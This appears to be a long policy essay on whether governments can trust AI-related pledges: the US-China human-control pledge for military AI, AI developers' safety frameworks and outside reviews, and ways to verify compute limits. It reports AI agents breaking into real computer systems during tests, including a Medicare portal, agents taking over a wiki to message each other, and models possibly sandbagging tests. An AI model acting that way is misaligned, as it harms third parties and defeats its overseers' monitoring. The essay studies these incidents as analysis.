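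The channel could matter for human control if a weapon ever fired without approval. The government that owned the weapon could send a message calling the attack a malfunction, and the other government would have to decide within hours whether to believe it. A deliberate attacker would have every reason to send the same message. The message would be more believable from a government that had already used the channel to report small, embarrassing accidents, so routine use in quiet years may be worth more than the promise to call in a crisis. It isn't obvious which line the two governments would use, because, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed in September to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

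### What would "involved" require?

Bessent's statements do not all promise the same thing. A promise to involve people in "any" military decision that AI makes would cover a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile. Since 1980, American warships have carried guns that can find, track and shoot at a missile without waiting for an order, and using a modern version of this software that way would break the promise. A rival should assume that neither government meant "any" literally.

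A ban on autonomy in "major" actions is easier to keep because it doesn't cover most of what soldiers do. It also lets each government decide what counts as major. A thousand drones could each make a minor decision to attack one vehicle and together destroy a division. A cyber operation that cut off a port's electricity might seem routine to the attacker but an act of war to the victim.

Bessent's remark about launching operations is narrower still. If a general approves an air campaign on Monday and software then chooses every target until Friday, the general has kept the promise, because a person was involved in launching the operation.

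Under the 2024 statement, people control the decision, whereas in Bessent's sentence the AI makes it and people are "involved". That could mean that they approve the decision, can veto it, or merely hear about it. It would be unfair to read too much into a spoken answer in a television interview, but the two governments have not published a written text to replace it.

Even a rule that a person must approve every strike may achieve little if that person has little time to decide. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The crew therefore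 had little basis for disagreeing with the computer.

Two armies can both truthfully say that a person approved every strike, yet differ widely in how many mistakes their operators catch. Suppose each army's system recommends 1,000 strikes, 50 of them mistaken. Operators with two minutes per strike and a separate camera view might catch 40 of the mistakes, letting ten through. Operators with five seconds and only the system's own display might catch five, letting 45 through. A better measure of human control would be how often operators reject a recommendation, compared with how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong once in 20 times and operators reject one recommendation in 1,000, their approval is close to a formality.

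Nuclear decisions allow more time, but only about 14 minutes from radar confirmation to impact, according to General Korobushin's account of the Soviet system. The 2024 statement would let AI systems produce the warning, estimate its reliability and rank the options, as long as a person made the final decision. In September 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than a handful of missiles. Petrov could overrule the computer because he had an independent reason to doubt it, which a leader who gets the warning, analysis and advice from the same software may lack.

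### The resemblance to no-first-use

Like the Soviet pledge of 1982, a human-control pledge concerns an order that nobody has yet given. China and the United States can keep it for years because there is no war to test it, so their compliance will show very little about what either would do in a war.

A rival also can't check the pledge from photographs, because a drone looks the same whether or not someone has to approve its attack. The approval requirement may be a setting in the software.

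The Soviet pledge and a pledge of human control are both weakest when time is short, and their exceptions cover the situation the other side fears most. The Soviet pledge left room to pre-empt a NATO strike that seemed imminent. Militaries are most likely to give up human control when missiles arrive too fast for a crew to assess, or when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. A commander who then switches to automatic mode can argue that a human still made the decision.

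Equipment and training may also give a rival reason to doubt the pledge. Lonergan lists what armed forces hope to get from AI, including targeting recommendations, command and control, and autonomous manoeuvre and target acquisition. Much of this is attractive because it saves time, and human approval takes time. A drone that can find its target after losing its radio link is equipped to do what the pledge may forbid. Having such a drone does not prove bad faith, any more than having a first-strike plan did in the Cold War. Better evidence would be that crews never practised fighting with the approval step in place, or that no operator in an exercise ever refused a recommendation.

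Even people inside a military system may not know how much of it humans control. If Korobushin and General Danilevich could disagree about whether a machine was able to launch their own country's nuclear weapons, a foreign government will struggle to find out how much a rival's air defences do by themselves.

### Where the resemblance ends

The tanks that Gorbachev withdrew from Eastern Europe would have needed time to return, but an army could remove the human approval step from thousands of drones overnight with a software update. A rival that correctly judged the pledge to be true might therefore be wrong a day later.

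Human control can also weaken without any decision to abandon it. An operator who reviews 30 recommendations an hour can spend two minutes on each. If engineers improve the system so that it produces 120 an hour, the operator has only 30 seconds for each. The government's policy has not changed and its diplomats can still repeat the pledge sincerely, even though each recommendation now gets much less human scrutiny.

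A breach of a pledge of human control might never come to light. Everyone would have known if a nuclear weapon had been used in Europe, even if the two sides disagreed about who was to blame. The damage from a strike involving AI, however, does not show whether a person approved it. The attacker holds the records that would show this, and can say afterwards that an officer gave the order. A government therefore risks less embarrassment by breaking this pledge than by breaking a no-first-use pledge.

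The human-control pledge is more credible than the Soviet pledge in one respect, its motive. The Soviet pledge did not outlast the conventional advantage behind it, but the fear of losing control of one's own weapons does not depend on the conventional balance. China warned in a 2021 position paper on military AI that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. According to Lonergan, Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the party. Yuyuan Tantian writes about models running out of control and escaping. An American president has similar reasons to keep software away from the decision to launch, whatever China does.

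This motive is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a leader who let a machine launch them would be giving up the most important decision in the state. It is much weaker for an officer defending an airbase against 200 drones, who has more to fear from reacting too slowly than from trusting the software. It may also fade as systems become more reliable and generals grow used to them. A rival can therefore trust the narrow statement of 2024 more than the broad one of 2026.

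### From pledge to order

A pledge is more credible once it has become an instruction that soldiers must follow. The United States had such an instruction on nuclear use before the 2024 statement. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 said that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers the information behind the decision as well as the decision itself. The statement therefore revealed little about American policy, but Xi's agreement to it was new.

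For other weapons, a Pentagon directive reissued in January 2023 required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require them to approve each shot. Autonomous weapons normally needed an extra review by senior officials, but the directive exempted some that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks under an operator's supervision. American officials had already concluded, then, that a person who watches and can intervene is sometimes enough. That position is defensible, but it requires much less than involving people in every military decision. The Chinese armed forces have published no comparable order.

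There is also no public sign that the Shenzhen understanding has changed these arrangements. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A Treasury secretary and a vice premier did the preparatory work for the September agreement, and neither commands troops. They may have had full authority to speak for their leaders. But Brezhnev's generals seem to have planned for nuclear war largely without him, so a rival has reason to ask whether anyone has told the officers who write the requirements for drones and air defences about it.

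### Is the pledge worth having?

The pledge's most practical benefit may be inside each government. An engineer or military lawyer who objects to removing an approval step can quote the president, and a minister who wants it removed has to explain why the leader's public promise doesn't apply. The Pentagon lawyers who reviewed missile-defence tests in the 1980s took their rules seriously even though Moscow could not see their reviews. A pledge only helps in this way if it is specific enough to quote against someone, and the word "involved" is barely specific enough.

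A pledge is also useful before either side believes the other, because it gives diplomats something to negotiate about. Once both governments accept that people should control certain decisions, either can ask the other which decisions those are and what the person in control must be able to see and refuse. Other countries can adopt the same standard, and a government that openly abandoned it would suffer some political damage.

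The danger is that a rival trusts the pledge too much. An American commander who thinks that a person controls every Chinese air-defence launch might send a patrol closer to the coast, expecting an operator to hesitate or radio a warning first. If the battery is in automatic mode, it shoots down the aircraft, and Beijing may not be able to say honestly who decided to fire.

Reassurance could also take the place of stricter rules. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent's plans, set out earlier that month, included exchanges on testing models but no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A voter who hears that the leaders have agreed to keep humans in charge could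 reasonably think they have dealt with the problem.

A pledge seems less likely to give false reassurance to soldiers than to politicians and the public. NATO never relied on the Soviet pledge, and Soviet leaders distrusted even the NATO plans that their allies' spies had stolen. A rival should expect people to make the decision on nuclear use, mainly because both leaders want to make it themselves. For military decisions that are made faster, it should plan as if there were no pledge.

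Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the Chinese government published its own sentence on major military actions, outsiders would at least know that the two leaders had made the same promise.

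## How much can a rival read into an AI developer's declared safety process?

The large American AI developers publish far more about their safety processes than either government has published about human control of weapons. A developer's main document is usually a safety framework, which sets capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer tests new models against these thresholds before release. For models that cross one, it promises safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft. Some companies also publish risk reports on how dangerous their models are with the safeguards in place, and incident reports when something goes wrong.

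Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, says that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, but that no other leading developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead with a model. Much of what outsiders know about failures in these processes therefore concerns Anthropic, but this does not mean that its process is worse than the others.

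### From a threshold to a release

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating research. The framework then in force defined the threshold as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced those risks.

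Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released the previous one. Anthropic was judging the safety of a model it wanted to sell, but it did some of the extra work that would have been required if it had decided the model had crossed the threshold.

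Analysts can't count an AI model's research ability the way Cold War analysts counted missile silos. Anthropic's risk report claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how its own staff used its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, agreed with the claim but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The miscounted answer looks like a slip, and the conclusion was probably right, but a reader with only the company's report would have had poor grounds for believing it.

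Two weeks after deciding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the threshold. A model now crosses it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic is then committed to pursuing the relevant goals in a published roadmap, though it says those goals are not hard commitments. Whether a model has crossed the threshold now matters less to its release.

### The promise to pause

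The same revision dropped a more famous promise. Anthropic had described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which many readers took to mean that it would stop work if the safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company had also promised protection strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, but the revision made this a recommendation for the whole industry instead.

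The company kept this commitment for a time, then publicly abandoned it and gave its reasons. The commitment also had a loophole: from the second version of the framework onwards, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic did little to correct people who thought the promise was binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter post, that many close observers thought the company had broken its word. They could have learned from the footnote that the promise depended on what competitors did, much as the Soviet no-first-use pledge depended on having the stronger army.

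Anthropic's best argument for the change is that a company required to stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find one. Williams and Freund accept this, and had doubted that the company would ever really pause, but they think it is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Both points seem right. The new framework may give a rival more accurate information, because a bad finding has milder consequences for the company, but it also weakens the restraint a rival may want.

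Smaller revisions can matter too. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to remove protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard it now uses. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change was public and may have been sensible, but a rule that a company can relax just before it takes effect constrains the company less than the wording suggests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

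### What METR could confirm

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on the models it had in mid-July. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that this risk was low. They did the review for METR in October, working only from the internal version of the report, and called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently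 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for their agreement matters to a rival because it may not hold for the next model. Good safeguards might also protect against that model, but the current model's limited ability would not. A single release could make the rating false, even if nobody at the company behaved differently.

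The internal version also contained examples, left out of the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission may have been innocent, since describing the gaps in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it, but it still gave the public too favourable a picture.

Outside access then improved. In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors had, with no company veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company could still remove confidential information. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models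 had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In public, the company said AI was accelerating it significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence accurately reflected the central estimate, but it hid the uncertainty from readers who wanted to know whether the company had reached a factor of two.

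METR then faced the same restriction when it published its own evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to report that cuts had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers at least learned how much was missing. A foreign government with its own AI industry is among the readers Anthropic wanted to keep this evidence from. That government has to rely on METR's word, and it may not trust a Californian nonprofit that uses Anthropic's offices and computers.

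### Failures that nobody seems to have intended

Other gaps arose because the organisation did not do what its leaders had announced. The August report disclosed that a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the discovery led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A rival who had read the earlier assessment would have shared Anthropic's own false belief.

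In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 test records, which it began doing only after similar trouble at OpenAI. In August, collecting records to show METR, an outside organization, helped Anthropic find a fourth case that the first search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

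Comparisons across companies have to rely on what each company discloses. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises that the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But a company that guards its weights well and keeps the details secret would also score zero. A rival can use the scores to see how much evidence is public, but not to conclude that eleven companies broke a promise.

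### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the Medicare health scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records. Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The date when the agency first contacted the company comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

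| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
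| 22 September | Agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| By 24 September | Government tells the public | 97 |

For more than half of the delay, OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. It found the breach in a review of billions of past runs. This was a failure of monitoring, and there is no sign that anyone was hiding the breach during those weeks. The next four weeks are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and did not disclose it. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner. The government took the last two weeks.

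*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. The published accounts mention no promise by OpenAI to warn foreign governments within a set time, so the delay may not have broken any declaration, but it may have been part of a pattern. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki that spring to exchange messages, and the company seems to have known for months before this became public.

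Given these dates, if OpenAI had published no incident report by the end of August, that would have given a rival almost no evidence that June had been quiet. Australia is an American ally, but if the agent had broken into a ministry in Beijing, Chinese investigators could have spent twelve weeks looking at an unexplained intrusion from an American company, and they would probably have suspected espionage.

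### The American government's own tests

The US government's safety process is harder to interpret than Anthropic's. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

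The order's disclaimer may still have been true, because the Commerce Department acted under a different power and the voluntary framework did not rule out compulsory decisions outside it. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials may have good reasons, since publishing a test of hacking ability would reveal what the government worries about and help developers prepare their models for the test.

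A foreign government could see that the models disappeared and returned 19 days later. This was strong evidence that Washington could stop a release, but it revealed much less about what officials had tested or what would make them stop the next one. Early access would also let the US armed forces or intelligence services explore a new model before anyone else had it. There is no public evidence that they have used early access this way, but a Chinese analyst who knows only that the state gets the model first has to consider the possibility.

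### Reading a process from outside

A rival can still learn something from a safety process it cannot inspect. The most useful passages are those that embarrass the company, such as the classifier gap or the fourth break-in, because a developer has little reason to invent them. Reports of what a model can do are also fairly reliable as a minimum estimate of its abilities. A claim that a model falls short of a threshold is much weaker evidence, since the company wants this to be true and may have tested the model poorly.

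A rival can also compare the eight versions of its framework that Anthropic has published since 2023. A foreign analyst would see that protection against theft by states went from a promise to a recommendation when it proved too expensive to guarantee, and would learn more from that change than from either version alone.

A developer's sacrifices deserve more weight than its declarations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument when the campaigner Nathan Calvin listed cases in which the company's conduct seemed not to match its principles. Amodei's reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), cites strict filters on biological questions, the delay of a powerful model and support for a Californian safety law. These acts did lose Anthropic money or political goodwill. But a rival may misread the reason for them, since a developer that holds back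 a model may think it dangerous, lack the computing power to serve it, or want to keep the advantage for itself.

### How close is the parallel with Biopreparat?

AI developers most clearly resemble Biopreparat in doing dual-use work inside a civilian organisation. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help people repair it or attack it, and a developer has to explore dangerous abilities to measure them.

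In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute was doing safety research and published the result. But a foreign intelligence service that detected only the traffic would have seen a British state agency running an unfiltered hacking system against outside targets. The test differed from an attack in its purpose, which is also how Article I of the BWC separates permitted work from prohibited work.

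Biopreparat's cover stories were deliberate lies, but none of the gaps in AI developers' processes described above is known to have begun as one. Developers made promises with exceptions, withdrew promises, or did the work badly. This should not completely reassure a rival, because a successful lie would still be undiscovered.

Commercial competition also makes a secret harder to keep. Soviet institutes had one customer, while AI companies have rivals, investors and critics who look for their mistakes. OpenAI's incidents led Anthropic to search its own records. But competition does not always favour openness, since it was also the reason for Anthropic's redactions and for abandoning the promise to pause.

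AI developers' employees also know more about their work than most of Biopreparat's staff were officially told. Anthropic shows unredacted risk reports to staff with ordinary clearance and lets them report breaches of the framework anonymously. Employees can also resign and talk to journalists, but until 2024 OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

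Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's help, which nobody could do with a Soviet anthrax strain. Such tests work best for common faults. A tester who made ten runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears in nine runs out of 43. Even with 43 runs, the chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs would be about 4 per cent. The British testers also had a version of the model that no foreign rival would get.

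False statements can bring legal trouble as well. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, and the threat of lawsuits may worry them more, particularly Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares and can face claims from investors if it misleads them. But the law does not require a developer to put all its promises in the document the state enforces. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and Calvin complains that it contains no binding rules on models used inside the company. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

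### Unreleased models, state projects and China

Most of these protections weaken when a company keeps a model to itself. In July 2026 Anthropic was using a model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. On a test of how well models could substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5. Customers and foreign laboratories cannot examine such a model. Anthropic described Model 2 in the August report, but its framework requires such a description only when the company decides that an internal model adds significant risk. Some outside scrutiny is possible, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of the risks from agents they used internally (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

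A classified model built for a government would be more like the Soviet case. The customer would not want the model's weaknesses described in a risk report, competitors might not know the model existed, and employees who described it could go to prison. A developer could follow its public framework for every commercial model and still reveal nothing about the classified one.

In China the protections are uneven. Developers there compete hard, and many publish their models' weights, so foreigners can run and test the models without permission. In this respect a rival may learn more about a Chinese model than about an American one that customers can reach only through the company's servers. The US government tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found them easier to hijack than American ones. Publishing the weights also weakens any declared safeguard, because users can remove filters from a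 model they run themselves.

Chinese declarations are harder than American ones to check against company practice. Seventeen firms signed safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. Regulators require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but the assessments concentrate on forbidden content and the detailed results stay private. An employee who exposed a failure at a laboratory working for the state would risk prosecution, and few Chinese newspapers could print the story. American engineers who exposed a failure on a classified project would face prosecution too. A rival can expect leaks and lawsuits over a commercial chatbot in the United States but not in China, and it should not count on them for a secret military model in either country.

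## Which AI declarations could a rival check?

A government that cannot count on leaks has to collect evidence itself. The easiest evidence to collect about AI concerns hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Researchers who design checks for future AI agreements have therefore mostly focused on chips, as Cold War negotiators focused on missile launchers.

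### What shows from outside

Satellites can find the largest sites. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, images of data centres that draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts show the main halls, substations, rows of backup generators and cooling-tower fans. Repeated images also show how fast construction is going. In the report, images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, did not always match what the companies had announced. But the images don't show how many chips are inside or what they are computing.

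Sites below about 10 megawatts are much harder to find, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. These results assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a rival could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. Electricity records would help only if the local utility handed them over, and a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

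A rival can learn more about chips from sales records than from photographs. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15 per cent. It attributes 1.12 million of the untraced chips to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 sites of 10,000 each.

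New chips are easier to follow, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and three firms make the specialised memory. A register that started at the factory could cover nearly every chip made from then on. Its main gap would be the chips already sold, much as the CFE treaty's was the tanks already moved east of the Urals.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for governments that agree to be checked. It covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Each government would declare its large groups of chips and what they were doing. A verifier would have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there were no hidden chips. A government that cheated would choose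 whichever check was easiest to evade, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check would detect the cheating.

They propose six "layers" of checks, each of which is supposed to answer all four questions without the others:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | The rival may have designed, made or tampered with the chips |
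| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted chips repeat part of it | Small violations fit inside the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff | Staff may lie well |
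| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating only part of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The verifier takes one copy, along with the data and code used next, and trains the model for a short stretch on secured chips. If the result roughly matches the next saved copy, that stretch probably happened as declared. Because the verifier chooses stretches at random, a developer who invents any of them risks being caught. However, researchers have found ways to fake these records and are still working on tests to detect the fakes.

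Some parts of the scheme exist. Nvidia and other firms have built chips with a feature called confidential computing, which can run an agreed program on two parties' data without showing either party the other's. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. But such features have a mixed security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Flaws in hardware often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

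Baker and colleagues give no date for the three technical layers and expect that a determined state could get around them until they are much further developed. Some of that work has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. The proposal does not cover finding undeclared sites.

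The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Staff would be allowed to see what their employer had declared and would meet the verifiers regularly in person, so the employer could not quietly stop them from reporting. Large projects offer many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. But a secret project would tell fewer people its purpose and vet them more carefully, as Biopreparat did. It will also need fewer engineers as AI takes over more of their work.

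Six layers may give less protection than six independent checks would, because several can miss the same violation. A small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The technical layers deal with hidden sites mainly by tracking chips from the factory or by making chips that will not run without permission, and neither method does much about chips already in private hands.

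### How long the tools would take

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want checks that would make a violation at least 100 times more costly, and they estimate how soon each check could be ready.

| Method | What it would check | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
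| Chip register and site inspections | Where chips are | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Hidden projects and broken rules | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Whether chips could train a large model together | Under 1 year |
| Power and network readings compared with an approved pattern | What kind of work chips are doing | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | Where chips are | 2–4 years |
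| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Which model the test results describe | 1–4 years |
| Repeating parts of declared work | What chips did | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices beside chips | What chips did, or may do | 2–5 years |

Limits on data flow would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections would hinder training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange large updates, but would still let chips answer users' questions, which involves sending out little more than text. Inspectors could install the slow connections and watch them with cameras without reading any code. However, developers are getting better at training models over slow connections, which could weaken this check.

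Giving inspectors direct access can also replace verification technology. An inspector who reads the code needs no new device, but code is among the things developers most want to hide.

Scher and Thiergart made these estimates in November 2024 and assumed strong political support. By their estimates, governments that wanted registers, inspections and interviews could have had them by the end of 2025. The dialogue that China and the United States agreed to in September 2026 includes none of them, so the delay is not only technical. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that video inspections of foreign data centres, and audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, would help enforce American export controls now and test tools for a later agreement.

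Nearly every method in the table checks where the chips are or what work they did. Proving that a test used the right model does not show how that model will behave in situations the testers did not think of, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer, or the model itself, may deliberately do badly on a test. Tests of released products are easier to arrange, but they miss private models. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and adjust the answers, and that a model's behaviour may not show how the model came to act that way. Interviews, whistleblowers and spies are the only methods here that could reveal what a government intends.

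### "We have no undeclared large training run"

The available tools are suited to checking declarations of large training runs. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which China and the United States would announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also have inspectors check the training code.

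How long a violator would need depends heavily on the limit. Four proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten would ban training above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The next table shows the time needed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>, assuming each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate.

| H100s | Power | Outward signs | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> |
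|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on so small a building | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 8 years |

If training runs were limited to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a violator who wanted to finish a larger run within a month would need a site that satellites can usually find. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, the violator could use a building that looks like a hotel. The draft treaty would require governments to report runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which 16 chips could reach in under three weeks.

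Suppose a government declares a site with 20,000 chips. Inspectors would first check that the chips were there. If somebody had moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, a random check of 60 serial numbers would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

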